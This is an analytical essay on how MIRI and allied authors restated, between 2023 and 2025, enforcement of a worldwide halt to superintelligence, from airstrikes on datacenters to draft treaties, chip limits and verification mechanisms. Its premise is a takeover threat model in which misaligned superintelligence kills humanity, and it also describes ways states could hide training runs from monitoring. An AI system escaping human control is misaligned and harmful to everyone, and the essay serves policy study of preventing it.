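# How proponents of an enforced halt to superintelligence restated its enforcement in 2024 and 2025

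## The 2023 proposal and what would count as changing it

In March 2023 the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for governments to stop the training of large artificial intelligence (AI) systems worldwide, and to use military force if a country outside the agreement went ahead (*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, 2023). Over the next two years his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and several groups with similar aims made much the same demand in strategy papers, a bestselling book, interviews and two draft treaties. By November 2025 the demand had become a legal text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the United States and China lead a group of states in limiting the size of training runs and the kinds of AI research allowed.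 The 2023 article's two sentences on military force, with the explanations Yudkowsky added soon afterwards, are the baseline for judging whether the later texts are milder.

TIME's author page for Eliezer Yudkowsky describes him as a decision theorist who leads research at MIRI and has worked since 2001 on aligning artificial general intelligence, which means getting an AI with the general abilities of a person to pursue the goals its makers intend. He founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The founders originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky alone signed the TIME article, but MIRI republished it on its blog, which ties the institute to the proposal.

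The proposal rests on a prediction about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone builds ASI with anything like present methods, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. Today's systems consist of huge arrays of numbers that nobody can read, and nobody knows how to make such a system care about human life. An AI that lacked that care and was far cleverer than its makers would use the matter of the planet, including people, for its own ends. He granted that people could in principle build ASI and survive, but he thought the science could easily take thirty years and that a first failure would leave nobody to try again. On this view, the danger is the same no matter who builds ASI or why, so a halt that leaves out one capable country protects no one, including that country's own citizens.

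### Training runs, chips and parties

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts little by little until the model does well on its training data. One such process, from random numbers to finished model, is a training run. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, or floating-point operations: single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. For language models a common rule of thumb is

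total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training text,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training runs use AI chips. Yudkowsky mostly called them "GPUs", for graphics processing units, because they descend from chips that draw pictures in computer games. An H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company NVIDIA, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that rate, one H100 would need more than 400 years for the run just described, and ten thousand working together would need about 17 days. A group of chips that share one job is a cluster, and the building that houses them, with its power supply and cooling, is a datacenter. A ban on large training runs quickly becomes a ban on certain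 buildings because a government can hope to find ten thousand chips and the electricity they use, but cannot see an algorithm from outside.

In treaty practice, a state that has joined an agreement and accepted its duties is a party, and any other state is a non-party. Yudkowsky wrote instead of "non-signatory" countries. A signatory is not always a party, because a state can sign a treaty and never ratify it, but the difference does not affect his proposal.

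### What the article asked for

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter published the same day, which called on AI labs to agree to a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He thought a six-month pause was better than none, but he refused to sign because he believed the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium, starting with the shutdown of every large GPU cluster and the end of every large training run.

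Under the moratorium, governments would set a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and would lower it over time. A fixed ceiling would permit increasingly capable systems, because researchers keep finding training methods that reach the same ability with less computation. If methods became twice as efficient every year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10²³ after three years to hold ability constant. Yudkowsky gave no starting figure or rate, and he named no institution that would set them. He also did not discuss how lowering the ceiling would make enforcement harder. Each reduction would outlaw training runs that were legal the year before, and because these runs need fewer chips, enforcers would have to police more runs at smaller scales.

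He allowed no exception for governments or militaries, so the countries policing the ban would have to close their own military programmes first. If the United States began the halt, he argued, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. He considered one exemption, for AI trained only on problems in biology and not on text from the internet, but said he would drop it immediately if it complicated matters.

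To stop the work from moving abroad, he asked for immediate multinational agreements and for the tracking of all GPUs sold. Taken literally, that includes graphics cards in home gaming computers as well as datacenter chips. The article's only means of detection are sales records and national intelligence services, and it does not propose inspectors.

The article became famous for a sentence in which Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Construction alone would justify a strike, even if no training run had started. The sentence sets no minimum size for the cluster, though the context implies a large one. Yudkowsky did not mention a warning, an inspection, sanctions or a vote before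 a strike. He also didn't discuss a country that joins the agreement and cheats, a case a lawyer would probably have addressed first. The word "rogue" is vague enough that some readers pictured a terrorist group or a reckless company rather than a state.

The second sentence on force concerns nuclear war and contains two demands. The first is that governments say openly in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". The second is that allied nuclear powers be willing to run "some risk" of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs. The second demand is much more modest, because the first ranks the two dangers without setting any upper limit on the acceptable risk of nuclear war. A later author could keep the second demand while dropping the ranking.

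The ranking follows from the prediction about superintelligence, as a little arithmetic makes plain (the arithmetic is not Yudkowsky's). Let *p* be the probability that a datacenter, left alone, leads to human extinction, and *q* the probability that destroying it leads to nuclear war. Suppose too that the strike really does remove the danger. Then the strike is the lesser evil when

*p* × (loss from extinction) > *q* × (loss from nuclear war).

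Someone who puts *p* close to one will accept almost any *q*, since extinction is the greater loss. Someone who puts *p* at 1 per cent, and thinks a nuclear war would kill half of humanity, will accept a strike only if *q* is below 2 per cent, counting only people now alive. A reader can therefore follow the reasoning and still find the policy appalling, because most of the disagreement is about *p*. The rest is about the supposition that a strike would work, since a country that loses one datacenter to bombs may build the next one under a mountain.

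### What Yudkowsky said he had meant

Some readers took the nuclear sentence as a threat to use nuclear weapons. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that would not give up the research. Yudkowsky rejected this reading on Twitter. He wrote that he had not proposed nuclear strikes on anyone and that the taboo on the first use of nuclear weapons still made sense to him. He meant that the allies should destroy the datacenter with conventional weapons, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. The nuclear risk was that the country under attack would retaliate.

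Yudkowsky is right about the wording of the article, and VICE's report is wrong. VICE's other objection still holds. An American airstrike on a datacenter in China, or a Chinese one on a datacenter in Texas, would start a war "full stop", and that war could become nuclear even if the first bombs were conventional. Yudkowsky did not deny this danger and asked governments to accept it. In his example, however, Britain, the United States and China stand together, and Russia is the country outside. The war that VICE described arises only if one of the two leading AI powers refuses to join.

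He also answered those who called the article a call for violence. He supported the use of force by states, under a law or treaty that people can read beforehand, and opposed attacks by individuals. In February 2023, before the article, he had taken the same position on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. He favoured an international ban on them, and so accepted in principle that police or even soldiers might shut a laboratory that broke it. He argued that every law ultimately rests on force, and that a treaty that works may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He cited George Orwell and Robert Heinlein for the rule that a political writer should state these consequences openly, so that an honest opponent can argue that they are too severe.

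He conceded to his critics that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them. An alliance announcing that it will strike a non-signatory would be "extraordinary", he acknowledged, even with Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. He kept the provision, arguing that a plan needing every country's consent would fail as soon as one refused, while a coalition prepared to strike non-signatories might succeed without Russia. He did not expect any government to adopt the policy, and he expected everyone to die. He wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to have other options available.

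Yudkowsky's reason for saying this in advance, even though the words were bound to alarm people, was the risk of war by miscalculation. Suppose the allies believe that a large cluster could kill their whole populations. They will then bomb a Russian cluster even if Russia is certain to reply with nuclear weapons, because they think they will die otherwise. Suppose also that Russia has vowed to answer any conventional attack with a nuclear one, and expects the allies to back down. Russia builds the cluster, the allies bomb it, and both end up in a war that neither chose. If the allies had stated their intention early and plainly, Russia could have decided not to build. Yudkowsky thought that unclear intentions of this kind had started both world wars. He pointed out that the reasoning holds even if the allies are mistaken about AI, since the danger comes from what they believe and will act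 on. He has kept to this view. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, his 2026 essay, describes the force behind a treaty as "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

The argument works only if Russia believes the announcement and knows exactly what would make the allies send bombers. The first condition is hard to meet because carrying out the threat could lead to the destruction of the allies' cities. The TIME article does not meet the second, because a government that read it could not have told how many chips it was allowed to own. A later text that gives the number meets a requirement of Yudkowsky's own reasoning, and the number alone does not make the policy gentler.

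### Eight points of comparison

A provision on force can change in eight ways. For each, the table gives Yudkowsky's 2023 position, drawn from the article and the posts, and an example of a milder rule.

| Point | Yudkowsky in 2023 | A milder rule, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use force | States, in a coalition that includes nuclear powers; never private persons | Only states with the approval of an international body |
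| Against whom | Countries outside the agreement; nothing on members that cheat | Only members, which have consented to the rules |
| On what trigger | Intelligence that an outsider is building a GPU cluster of unstated size | Proof of a training run above a published limit |
| By what means | A conventional airstrike on the datacenter | Seizure of chips, or sabotage that kills no one |
| After what earlier steps | None in the article; the posts mention sanctions as a price of treaties, without making them a first step | A warning, an inspection and sanctions, in that order |
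| Under what limits and review | None | Force against the facility only, with a review by a court or council |
| At what nuclear risk | "Some risk" of retaliation; no first use of nuclear weapons | No strikes on countries with nuclear weapons |
| How prominently | Two sentences, near the end of an article in a mass-circulation magazine | A clause in a technical annex |

The first seven points are judged by what would happen in particular cases. A later text has *softened* a point if there are situations where the 2023 position permits force and the later text forbids it, delays it or replaces it with something less destructive. It has *hardened* a point if it permits force where Yudkowsky's 2023 position did not. It is *more specific* if it adds a missing figure, procedure or responsible body and leaves the range of permitted force roughly the same. A point is *unchanged* if both texts lead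 to the same result in the same cases, even if the wording differs, as when "kinetic action" replaces "airstrike". For prominence, which concerns placement and emphasis, "softened" means only that readers are less likely to notice the mention of force.

Some of these judgements are uncertain because the 2023 proposal was vague. It did not define "large" with a number, so any number is more specific. A threshold that covers only the world's biggest datacenters keeps the policy close to what most readers would have understood, while one low enough to cover a university laboratory extends it. An author who leaves airstrikes out of a book for the general public has made them less prominent, but has not withdrawn them unless he writes that he has or publishes a rule that excludes them.

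The points can also change independently. A treaty might soften enforcement by requiring sanctions before any strike, but harden it by extending the threat to members as well as outsiders. Nobody has agreed on how to weigh such changes against each other, so a fair description has to say which point changed and in which direction instead of giving a single verdict.

An early case is Yudkowsky's own TED talk from the same year. According to *A Transcription of the TED Talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he offered as his "best bad take" an international coalition that bans large training runs, tracks all GPU sales, monitors all datacenters, and will risk a shooting conflict to destroy "an unmonitored datacenter in a non-signatory country". The threat is still aimed at countries outside the agreement, but it covers fewer cases. A country that let monitors in would apparently be safe from attack without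 joining, an option the article had not offered. The talk also added the monitoring of datacenters, though he did not say who would do it. Unlike the article, his sentence about conflict between nations does not explicitly mention nuclear war, which makes the nuclear risk less prominent without reducing it.

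## What MIRI's strategy and research papers said about enforcement before the book

Between January 2024 and August 2025, MIRI published a great deal about why governments should halt work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, but very little about what should happen to a country that refused. The airstrike that made the 2023 article famous does not appear in MIRI's strategy statements or in its 2024 paper on checking compliance with a treaty. Attacks on datacenters reappeared in 2025, first as part of a scenario that MIRI's researchers called reckless, and a few months later as a possible way to enforce their own treaty.

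### The strategy statements of 2024

In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and public communication would now probably come before the technical AI safety research MIRI had done for much of the previous decade. He wrote that such research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The policy goal was an agreement among the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood these systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users.

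On enforcement, Bourgon mostly pointed to Yudkowsky's 2023 article. He presented its moratorium as what Yudkowsky considered the minimum, enforced by an international agreement "with actual teeth". He did not name the airstrike, but he referred readers to the copy of the article on the web forum LessWrong, which includes the airstrike passage and clarifications Yudkowsky had added in his defence. Bourgon admitted that such an agreement would obviously be hard to enforce, and that this had until recently led MIRI to put more hope in technical research. He still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that it had a better chance than anything else.

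Since governments might not agree to a moratorium, Bourgon proposed an "off switch" as a second-best goal. Governments would prepare the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, in case they later decided to. This is easier to accept than a moratorium because a minister who doubts that AI will kill anyone can still agree that the state should be able to stop a dangerous project. Governments also don't have to decide yet what would happen to a country that kept its own projects running.

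In May MIRI followed with its *2024 Communications Strategy*, written by its communications manager, which gave the objective as "Shut it Down". The main audience was policymakers and their staff, then the advisers they trust, especially those with a background in national security, and the general public. The manager rejected advice from several people to be more diplomatic, arguing that many other groups already watered down their staff's beliefs for the public and that only "the full unvarnished message" would move governments to act.

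The strategy does not mention sanctions, strikes or war. This is weak evidence that MIRI had dropped the idea, because the strategy is a plan for reaching people and leaves out nearly everything else a treaty would contain, including any ceiling on training runs. A footnote mentions international controls on computing power strong enough to halt dangerous development, but gives no details. MIRI planned to put those in a short book for general readers and a longer online reference for the complications that the book would have to skip. It also wanted a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, who wrote the airstrike sentence. The reason it gave was that too much already depended on his time and energy.

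MIRI repeated this goal in other announcements that year. In the *April 2024 Newsletter*, its staff hoped for agreements that would put the brakes on frontier development "for a very long time". In December, MIRI (2024) warned that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international government effort to suspend frontier AI research. MIRI also said in a review of its communications work that it was not making all of that work public, so outsiders cannot know what its staff told officials about enforcement in private.

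In the same year, according to its own timeline, MIRI started a programme on technical AI governance. Its Technical Governance Team aimed for better coordination between countries, tighter security at AI developers, "development safeguards" and better regulation. The safeguards would let governments shut down dangerous AI development if there was broad international agreement on the need. That condition leaves out a country that refuses to join, which was the target of the airstrike proposed in 2023. Yet MIRI had called the TIME article "our piece" when it announced its new leadership. The team also recommended the article to newcomers as a short introduction to the risk, so it probably did not want to disown the airstrike proposal.

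### Checking compliance

In November 2024, two of the team's researchers examined how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, defined verification as the processes and tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. They assumed worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also assumed that a cheating state would be ready to spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and perhaps billions more on hiding it. They wanted controls that would make a forbidden training run take such a state more than a hundred times as long.

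Scher and Thiergart worked through three tasks, starting with finding the chips. Inspectors can visit declared datacenters, count the chips and leave cameras behind, and they could start at once if governments let them in. Alternatively, a chip's location can be roughly verified by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that reaches the server within ten milliseconds of its signal comes from at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, and a state that extracts the key can have another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart thought chips secure enough to resist this were at least two years away.

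Another task is to show that known chips are not taking part in a large training run. The owner can keep a register of what each chip has done, and a verifier can repeat a sample of the work in a datacenter that both sides trust. If the register is accurate and too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run, the owner cannot have carried one out. Scher and Thiergart also liked a simpler method, which lets a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but only very slowly with anything outside the group. Some rough figures, not theirs, show why this might work. When several groups of chips train one model, they must repeatedly exchange updates to its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one exchange comes to 200 gigabytes. That would take more than two days over a link that carries one megabyte a second, and a training run needs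 a great many exchanges. The same link could carry about 250,000 tokens of text a second, which is plenty for a finished model answering questions. The method's weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication.

The remaining task is to confirm the results when one country tests another's AI model. The tester has to know that the model being tested is the one in use, and the owner has to know that the tester is not stealing it. Some NVIDIA chips have a protected mode that runs only code both sides have approved, though it may not withstand an attack by a determined state. Scher and Thiergart also recommended interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which can expose many kinds of violation and need no new hardware. Most of the technical methods they described still needed years of development.

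The paper does not address what happens after an inspector finds a violation. It calls enforcement "out of scope" and also excludes the sharing of benefits, scientific collaboration and the rules for withdrawing from a treaty. It describes a worldwide pause on frontier development as a more ambitious goal and leaves the verification of such a pause for later work.

Leaving enforcement out was natural, because most of these methods need the cooperation of the inspected state. A country outside the treaty would not admit inspectors or keep a register for them. Scher and Thiergart therefore had little reason to mention the non-member country that Yudkowsky wanted to bomb, and wrote mainly about members that cheat, which he had not discussed.

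Still, their findings bear on Yudkowsky's reliance on intelligence services. Scher and Thiergart thought that spies might find a site with more than 50,000 chips, but that a state could hide smaller ones or spread a single training run over several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. They preferred to track the chips from the handful of factories that make them. If they are right, airstrikes will often lack a known target. Controlling the supply of chips will also make airstrikes less necessary, because a country that cannot obtain the chips cannot build a cluster.

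### The off switch and the threat of sabotage

In May 2025 the team published a much broader document, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which listed about 400 research questions for the American national security community and AI policy researchers. Barnett and Scher grouped most of the questions under four scenarios for the coming years and rated the dangers of each scenario.

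| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI together, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | The American government races to build superintelligence and dominate the field | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Companies carry on much as they do now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
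| Threat of sabotage | Rival states keep AI weak by threatening to wreck each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They favoured the off switch, which they defined as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority stop all dangerous AI development and use for decades. The authority might be the American government, the United Nations Security Council or a coalition of states. To build the switch, governments would need to know where the chips are, how to monitor them, who may order a shutdown and on what evidence. Once ordered, the halt could have up to three stages: an emergency response to any AI system already out of control, a pause of months or years to allow time to build permanent institutions, and a long moratorium. The United States might have to pause alone at first and use its lead to negotiate with other countries.

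Barnett and Scher called the halt "collectively enforced", but they raised questions instead of listing penalties. One was what the escalation ladder, the series of increasingly severe responses to a violation, would look like. They left that mostly to the American government because it has the expertise, and suggested only the milder responses, such as sending in inspectors or reviewing a datacenter's logs. They wrote that the institutions needed for monitoring and enforcement were not their area. They mentioned sanctions once, along with tax breaks, in a list of ways to get countries to place their chips under common control. They also wrote that the United States might find it politically easier to "force other countries to halt first", but did not say how.

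They wrote far more freely about destruction when they came to the threat of sabotage, a form of the deterrence that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed earlier that year. States would begin with cyberattacks or corrupted training data and could go as far as destroying datacenters and chip factories. Barnett and Scher cited American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. The threat keeps AI weak only while

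time to detect a project + time to sabotage it < breakout time,

where breakout time is how long a state needs to advance in secret beyond the permitted level. If spies need four months to find a project and the attackers three months to prepare, a rival that needs only six months gets through. Repeated attacks may also stop working as each side learns to defend itself.

Barnett and Scher asked how to make this kind of deterrence less dangerous. Countries could dismantle datacenters to lengthen breakout times, or ban datacenters in bunkers and on submarines so that the threat of strikes stays credible. They could also show that their strikes would hit only datacenters, not cities. The two researchers asked for a "palatable and viable version" of putting bombs under each other's datacenters, but they called the whole strategy "reckless and dangerous" and refused to endorse it. They thought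 destroying datacenters would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China, and that two countries deterring each other might still rush to build superintelligence for profit.

Barnett and Scher opposed sabotage as a substitute for an agreement, whereas Yudkowsky wanted airstrikes in support of one, so their objection does not rule out his proposal. They did not say whether a coalition with a working treaty should bomb a country that refused to join. Their table gives the halt a low rating for risk of war because they described countries that build and enforce it together. If Russia stayed out and the coalition bombed its datacenters, the risk would be much closer to the high rating they gave to sabotage.

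### The treaty in draft

By late August 2025 the team had a treaty text of sixteen articles, which Scher (2025) presented in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a seminar talk at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. He warned that his colleagues had not reviewed the slides and that the content might change. Most of his argument concerned whether the treaty would stop AI progress if countries adopted it. He acknowledged that small datacenters are hard to find and that a ban on AI research is hard to verify. He called banning AI research "only a little crazy" and cited arms control treaties as precedents.

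Scher presented enforcement as the answer to the objection that countries might do the dangerous work anyway. He applied it both to members that stop following the rules and to countries that never join, which covers more than Yudkowsky's article did. He asked "what should you be willing to do as a country" to stop dangerous work from continuing, a phrase close to the 2023 demand that governments "be willing to" destroy a datacenter. FAR.AI's summary of his talk lists sanctions and "infrastructure destruction" among the measures he explored. Destruction need not mean bombs, since a cyberattack can also wreck a datacenter, but the summary lists it as a way to enforce MIRI's own treaty, whereas earlier it had appeared in a rival scenario.

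### Why the airstrike was missing

An omission suggests a change of mind only if an author who still held the old view would probably have mentioned it. If, for example, researchers who still favour airstrikes would leave them out of a paper on verification 95% of the time, and researchers who no longer favour them would always do so, the omission multiplies the odds of a change of mind by 1/0.95, or only about 1.05. The factor should be larger for a strategy statement that comes with a promise to tell the whole truth, though nobody can quantify it.

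A division of labour best explains how the research papers treat enforcement. Scher and Thiergart openly excluded it, along with several uncontroversial subjects. Barnett and Scher left the escalation ladder to the government and explained why. MIRI's staff page lists Scher's field as international coordination with an emphasis on verification. Both papers also include a notice that they do not represent MIRI as a whole, so even an explicit rejection of airstrikes in them would not have established the institute's position.

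The choice of audience probably had some influence on the strategy statements. MIRI offered the off switch as a "less dramatic request", and Barnett and Scher's research questions included which words to use and avoid with decision makers. A policymaker who read only the two strategy documents would not learn that the plan might involve bombing, so they give it less prominence than the 2023 article did. But the wish to reassure officials cannot be the whole explanation, because MIRI had publicly refused to adjust its message to please people, and its researchers discussed the destruction of datacenters at length in a paper for the national security community.

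A change of mind is the explanation with the least support. Bourgon cited the 2023 article as a description of the minimum, and the Technical Governance Team gave it to newcomers. Neither expressed reservations about force. Scher declared enforcement out of scope in November 2024. Nine months later, once he had a treaty to enforce, he was discussing the destruction of infrastructure.

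## What the 2025 book and its online answers say about force

In 2025 Yudkowsky himself returned to the airstrike in a book for general readers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, came out on 16 September and reached the *New York Times* bestseller lists by early October. The title restates the prediction behind the 2023 article, and the last part of the book is about how to prevent it. At 256 pages, the book left many objections unanswered, so Yudkowsky and Soares addressed them on a companion website, much as MIRI had planned in 2024. The book is more definite about force than the website's answer to the same question.

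### Eight chips and a ban on research

The book proposes a worldwide ban on developing more capable AI. Governments would first gather all the computing power that could train or run more powerful systems into places where observers from several treaty states can monitor it. Nobody knows how to calculate how many chips would be fatal, so Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a low limit, such as eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. Keeping nine in a garage without monitoring would be illegal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these passages at length in his *Book Review* (2025), wrote that he too had once found such limits insane.

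Eight chips do seem harmless at present, since eight H100s would need more than fifty years to complete a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But suppose researchers doubled the efficiency of training every year for ten years (an illustration, not a forecast from the book). Training a model of the same ability would then take about a thousandth of the computation, and the eight chips would finish in about three weeks. The effectiveness of a fixed limit on chips therefore depends on controlling research, and Yudkowsky and Soares also want to make it illegal to publish work on more efficient and powerful AI techniques. In 2023 Yudkowsky had proposed dealing with the same problem by lowering the ceiling on training runs over time.

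*But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, defends the low number. It argues that because nine H100s cost at least $270,000, a limit that is too low would hamper only a few people with interesting projects, while one that is too high would kill everyone. It admits that something would be lost. It also expects the limit to become less useful over time, because even if nobody trained a new model, people could learn from existing ones how to build AI with less hardware.

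A ban at this level covers sites far too small for a foreign government to see. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that states could find every relevant datacenter as long as a leading AI takes more than 100,000 chips to train. Each chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a large site needs as much power as a small city and gives off so much heat that hiding it inside a mountain would not help much. They estimate that running 10,000 chips on diesel generators would take a tank truck of fuel a day, and running 200,000 would take twenty. Nine chips, however, use only as much power as nine homes, which satellites could not detect. Below the size of a large datacenter, the ban would depend on tracking chips from the factory and on ordinary policing.

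Yudkowsky and Soares ask political leaders to signal that they would welcome a treaty. They do not ask any country to stop on its own and fall behind. They say politicians who are not convinced should at least make it possible to stop AI later, which is close to the "off switch" that MIRI had offered as its second-best goal.

### When a nuclear power refuses

The passage on military force describes the hardest case, in which the United States, Britain, China and Russia all take the danger seriously, but another country with nuclear weapons thinks it is nonsense and expects advanced AI to make everyone rich. That country starts building a datacenter to push AI further.

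In the book's account, the other powers must first tell this country that they fear the datacenter and ask it not to build. They must make clear that if it builds anyway, they will have to destroy the site by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes". They should explain that they are acting out of terror for their own lives and their children's, not to force the country into obedience. If it threatens to respond with nuclear weapons, they will have to attack the datacenter anyway, because "datacenters can kill more people than nuclear weapons". They should also offer to let it join the treaty on equal terms, with its GPUs monitored in the same way as everyone else's.

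Yudkowsky and Soares chose a case in which the threat is hardest to carry out, and still wrote that the allies "will have to" strike, not just that they should consider it. The country could avoid a strike by accepting the offer of membership. It would keep its chips, under inspection, and give up only the work that the members have also given up.

The passage leaves out details that a government would want to know. It does not give the size at which a datacenter becomes a target. The limit of eight chips determines what is illegal, but no reader would take it as the threshold for bombing. The passage also does not specify which body decides whether the warning has failed, or how long the country has to reply.

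The book still rules out attacks by private individuals. It does so in a two-sentence footnote, according to *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*. The footnote says that such violence would not work, even if readers feel desperate.

### The online answer

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss military force only after arguing at length that it should seldom be needed. They begin *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* by answering that no nation would if it understood the threat. They argue that a government that knew superintelligence would kill everyone, including its own leaders, would gain nothing by rushing ahead and would want to join a treaty and help enforce it. Their example is North Korea, which broke international law to acquire nuclear weapons but has not fired them at its enemies,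 because it knows that nobody wins a nuclear war.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people who expect a country to defect are imagining a leader who believes AI has a 95 per cent chance of bringing its creator wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They concede that some state might believe those odds, and that some state might be reckless enough to take them. But they think the evidence is against those odds and that building superintelligence would be global suicide.

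The rest of the answer is about deterring this gambler. Suppose the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all believe that their survival depends on nobody building superintelligence. If they announce that they will treat any attempt as a threat to their lives and are ready to defend themselves, a leader who disagrees about AI will probably still not want to test them. The coalition doesn't have to change this leader's mind about AI, because its threat gives them more to lose by building it.

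Yudkowsky and Soares write that military force by the treaty's members "may be required" if a state continues despite international pressure. They call this "not ideal" and want every effort made to warn states in advance that force would follow, so that nobody has to use it because of a miscalculation. Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2023 with Russia as the adversary. They argue that limited military action, "or even war, if a non-compliant nation chooses to escalate", is justified if anything is, because its purpose is to save the human race. They cite precedents including the control of nuclear weapons since 1945 and a limited American strike on Iran in June 2025.

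The nuclear precedent is weaker than the book suggests. Several countries acquired nuclear weapons in the past eighty years, and the world survived because a country can own a bomb without using it. The book argues that a single superintelligence would kill everyone. If that is right, a system of control that stopped all but a handful of countries, which would be a fair success with nuclear weapons, would still end in extinction with AI.

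### Would leaders who understood the danger stay in?

The claim that an informed state has no motive to defect is strongest if its leaders are nearly certain of death. Let *p* be a leader's estimate of the chance that building superintelligence kills everyone, *V* the value to him of surviving under the treaty, and *G* the extra value of controlling a superintelligence that does not kill him. If death counts as zero and the treaty holds everywhere else, he gains by building when

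(1 − *p*)(*V* + *G*) > *V*, which is the same as *G* > *V* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

At 5 per cent, world power has to be worth only a nineteenth as much to him as survival, and at 25 per cent, a third as much. At 95 per cent it has to be worth nineteen times as much, and hardly any sane person would value it so highly. The formula is an illustration and does not come from the book. The argument is therefore very strong for a leader who shares the authors' estimate, but much weaker for one whose estimate is much lower.

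Even a leader who accepts a high figure for *p* has to trust the treaty. If he is sure that a rival will secretly build superintelligence anyway, and thinks the danger is the same whoever builds it, he gains nothing by holding back except perhaps some time. Building first gives him the small chance of a good outcome, which disappears only if *p* is exactly 100 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a treaty needs real monitoring, but they present it as a precaution against states that have not understood the danger. Governments that do understand it need monitoring too, because it gives them a reason to believe that the others are complying.

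Studying the question does not clearly lead people to the authors' estimate of the chance of extinction. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has helped to write forecasts of AI disaster, estimates in his *Book Review* (2025) that MIRI puts that chance at about 95 to 99 per cent. Most people in AI safety, he writes, think there is some chance of a catastrophe, perhaps 5, 15 or 30 per cent, and his own estimate is below 25. These people know the arguments well. Mowshowitz agrees with the book's thesis only after adding the word "probably".

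In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) lists three disputed steps in the argument: how hard it is to align a superintelligence, how likely a misaligned one would be to defeat humanity, and what will happen before one exists. On the third, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp break between AIs too weak to be dangerous and AIs too strong to stop, so methods tested on the weak ones would fail on the first strong one. If progress is gradual, engineers might use each generation of AI to make the next one safer, and accidents might frighten governments into acting. Clara Collier writes in Asterisk's *More Was Possible* that the rapid feedback loop in which AIs improve AIs is probably the most controversial premise, even among people who worry about superintelligence.

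The anonymous *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is the closest of these reviews to a government adviser's reaction, as its writer has a background in social science and national security. The book moved the reviewer towards worrying about extinction but "definitely did not convince" them. They could not see why there would be no period in which an AI might attack humanity and lose.

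Yudkowsky and Soares tend to describe people who put the risk lower than they do as failing to understand. But a minister could follow the book's whole argument and still put the risk at 10 per cent. Scher and colleagues allow for this in the November 2025 agreement, asking what governments should do if the risk of extinction is "only" 10 per cent, a figure they attribute to other leading experts. A government that accepts that figure has an excellent reason to sign a treaty, but it could still be tempted to cheat.

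In the printed book, agreement on a halt requires less belief in the danger than it does on the website. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the closing pages that if people believed a sixteenth of what they believe, there would be treaties within the month to monitor and control advanced chips. If that means a sixteenth of their estimate of the risk, it is about 6 per cent, close to the 5 per cent at which, according to the website, some state can be expected to gamble. Both may be right, because leaders differ in how much risk they will take for power. Most governments might sign at 6 per cent while one carried on, which Yudkowsky and Soares think would be enough to cause catastrophe.

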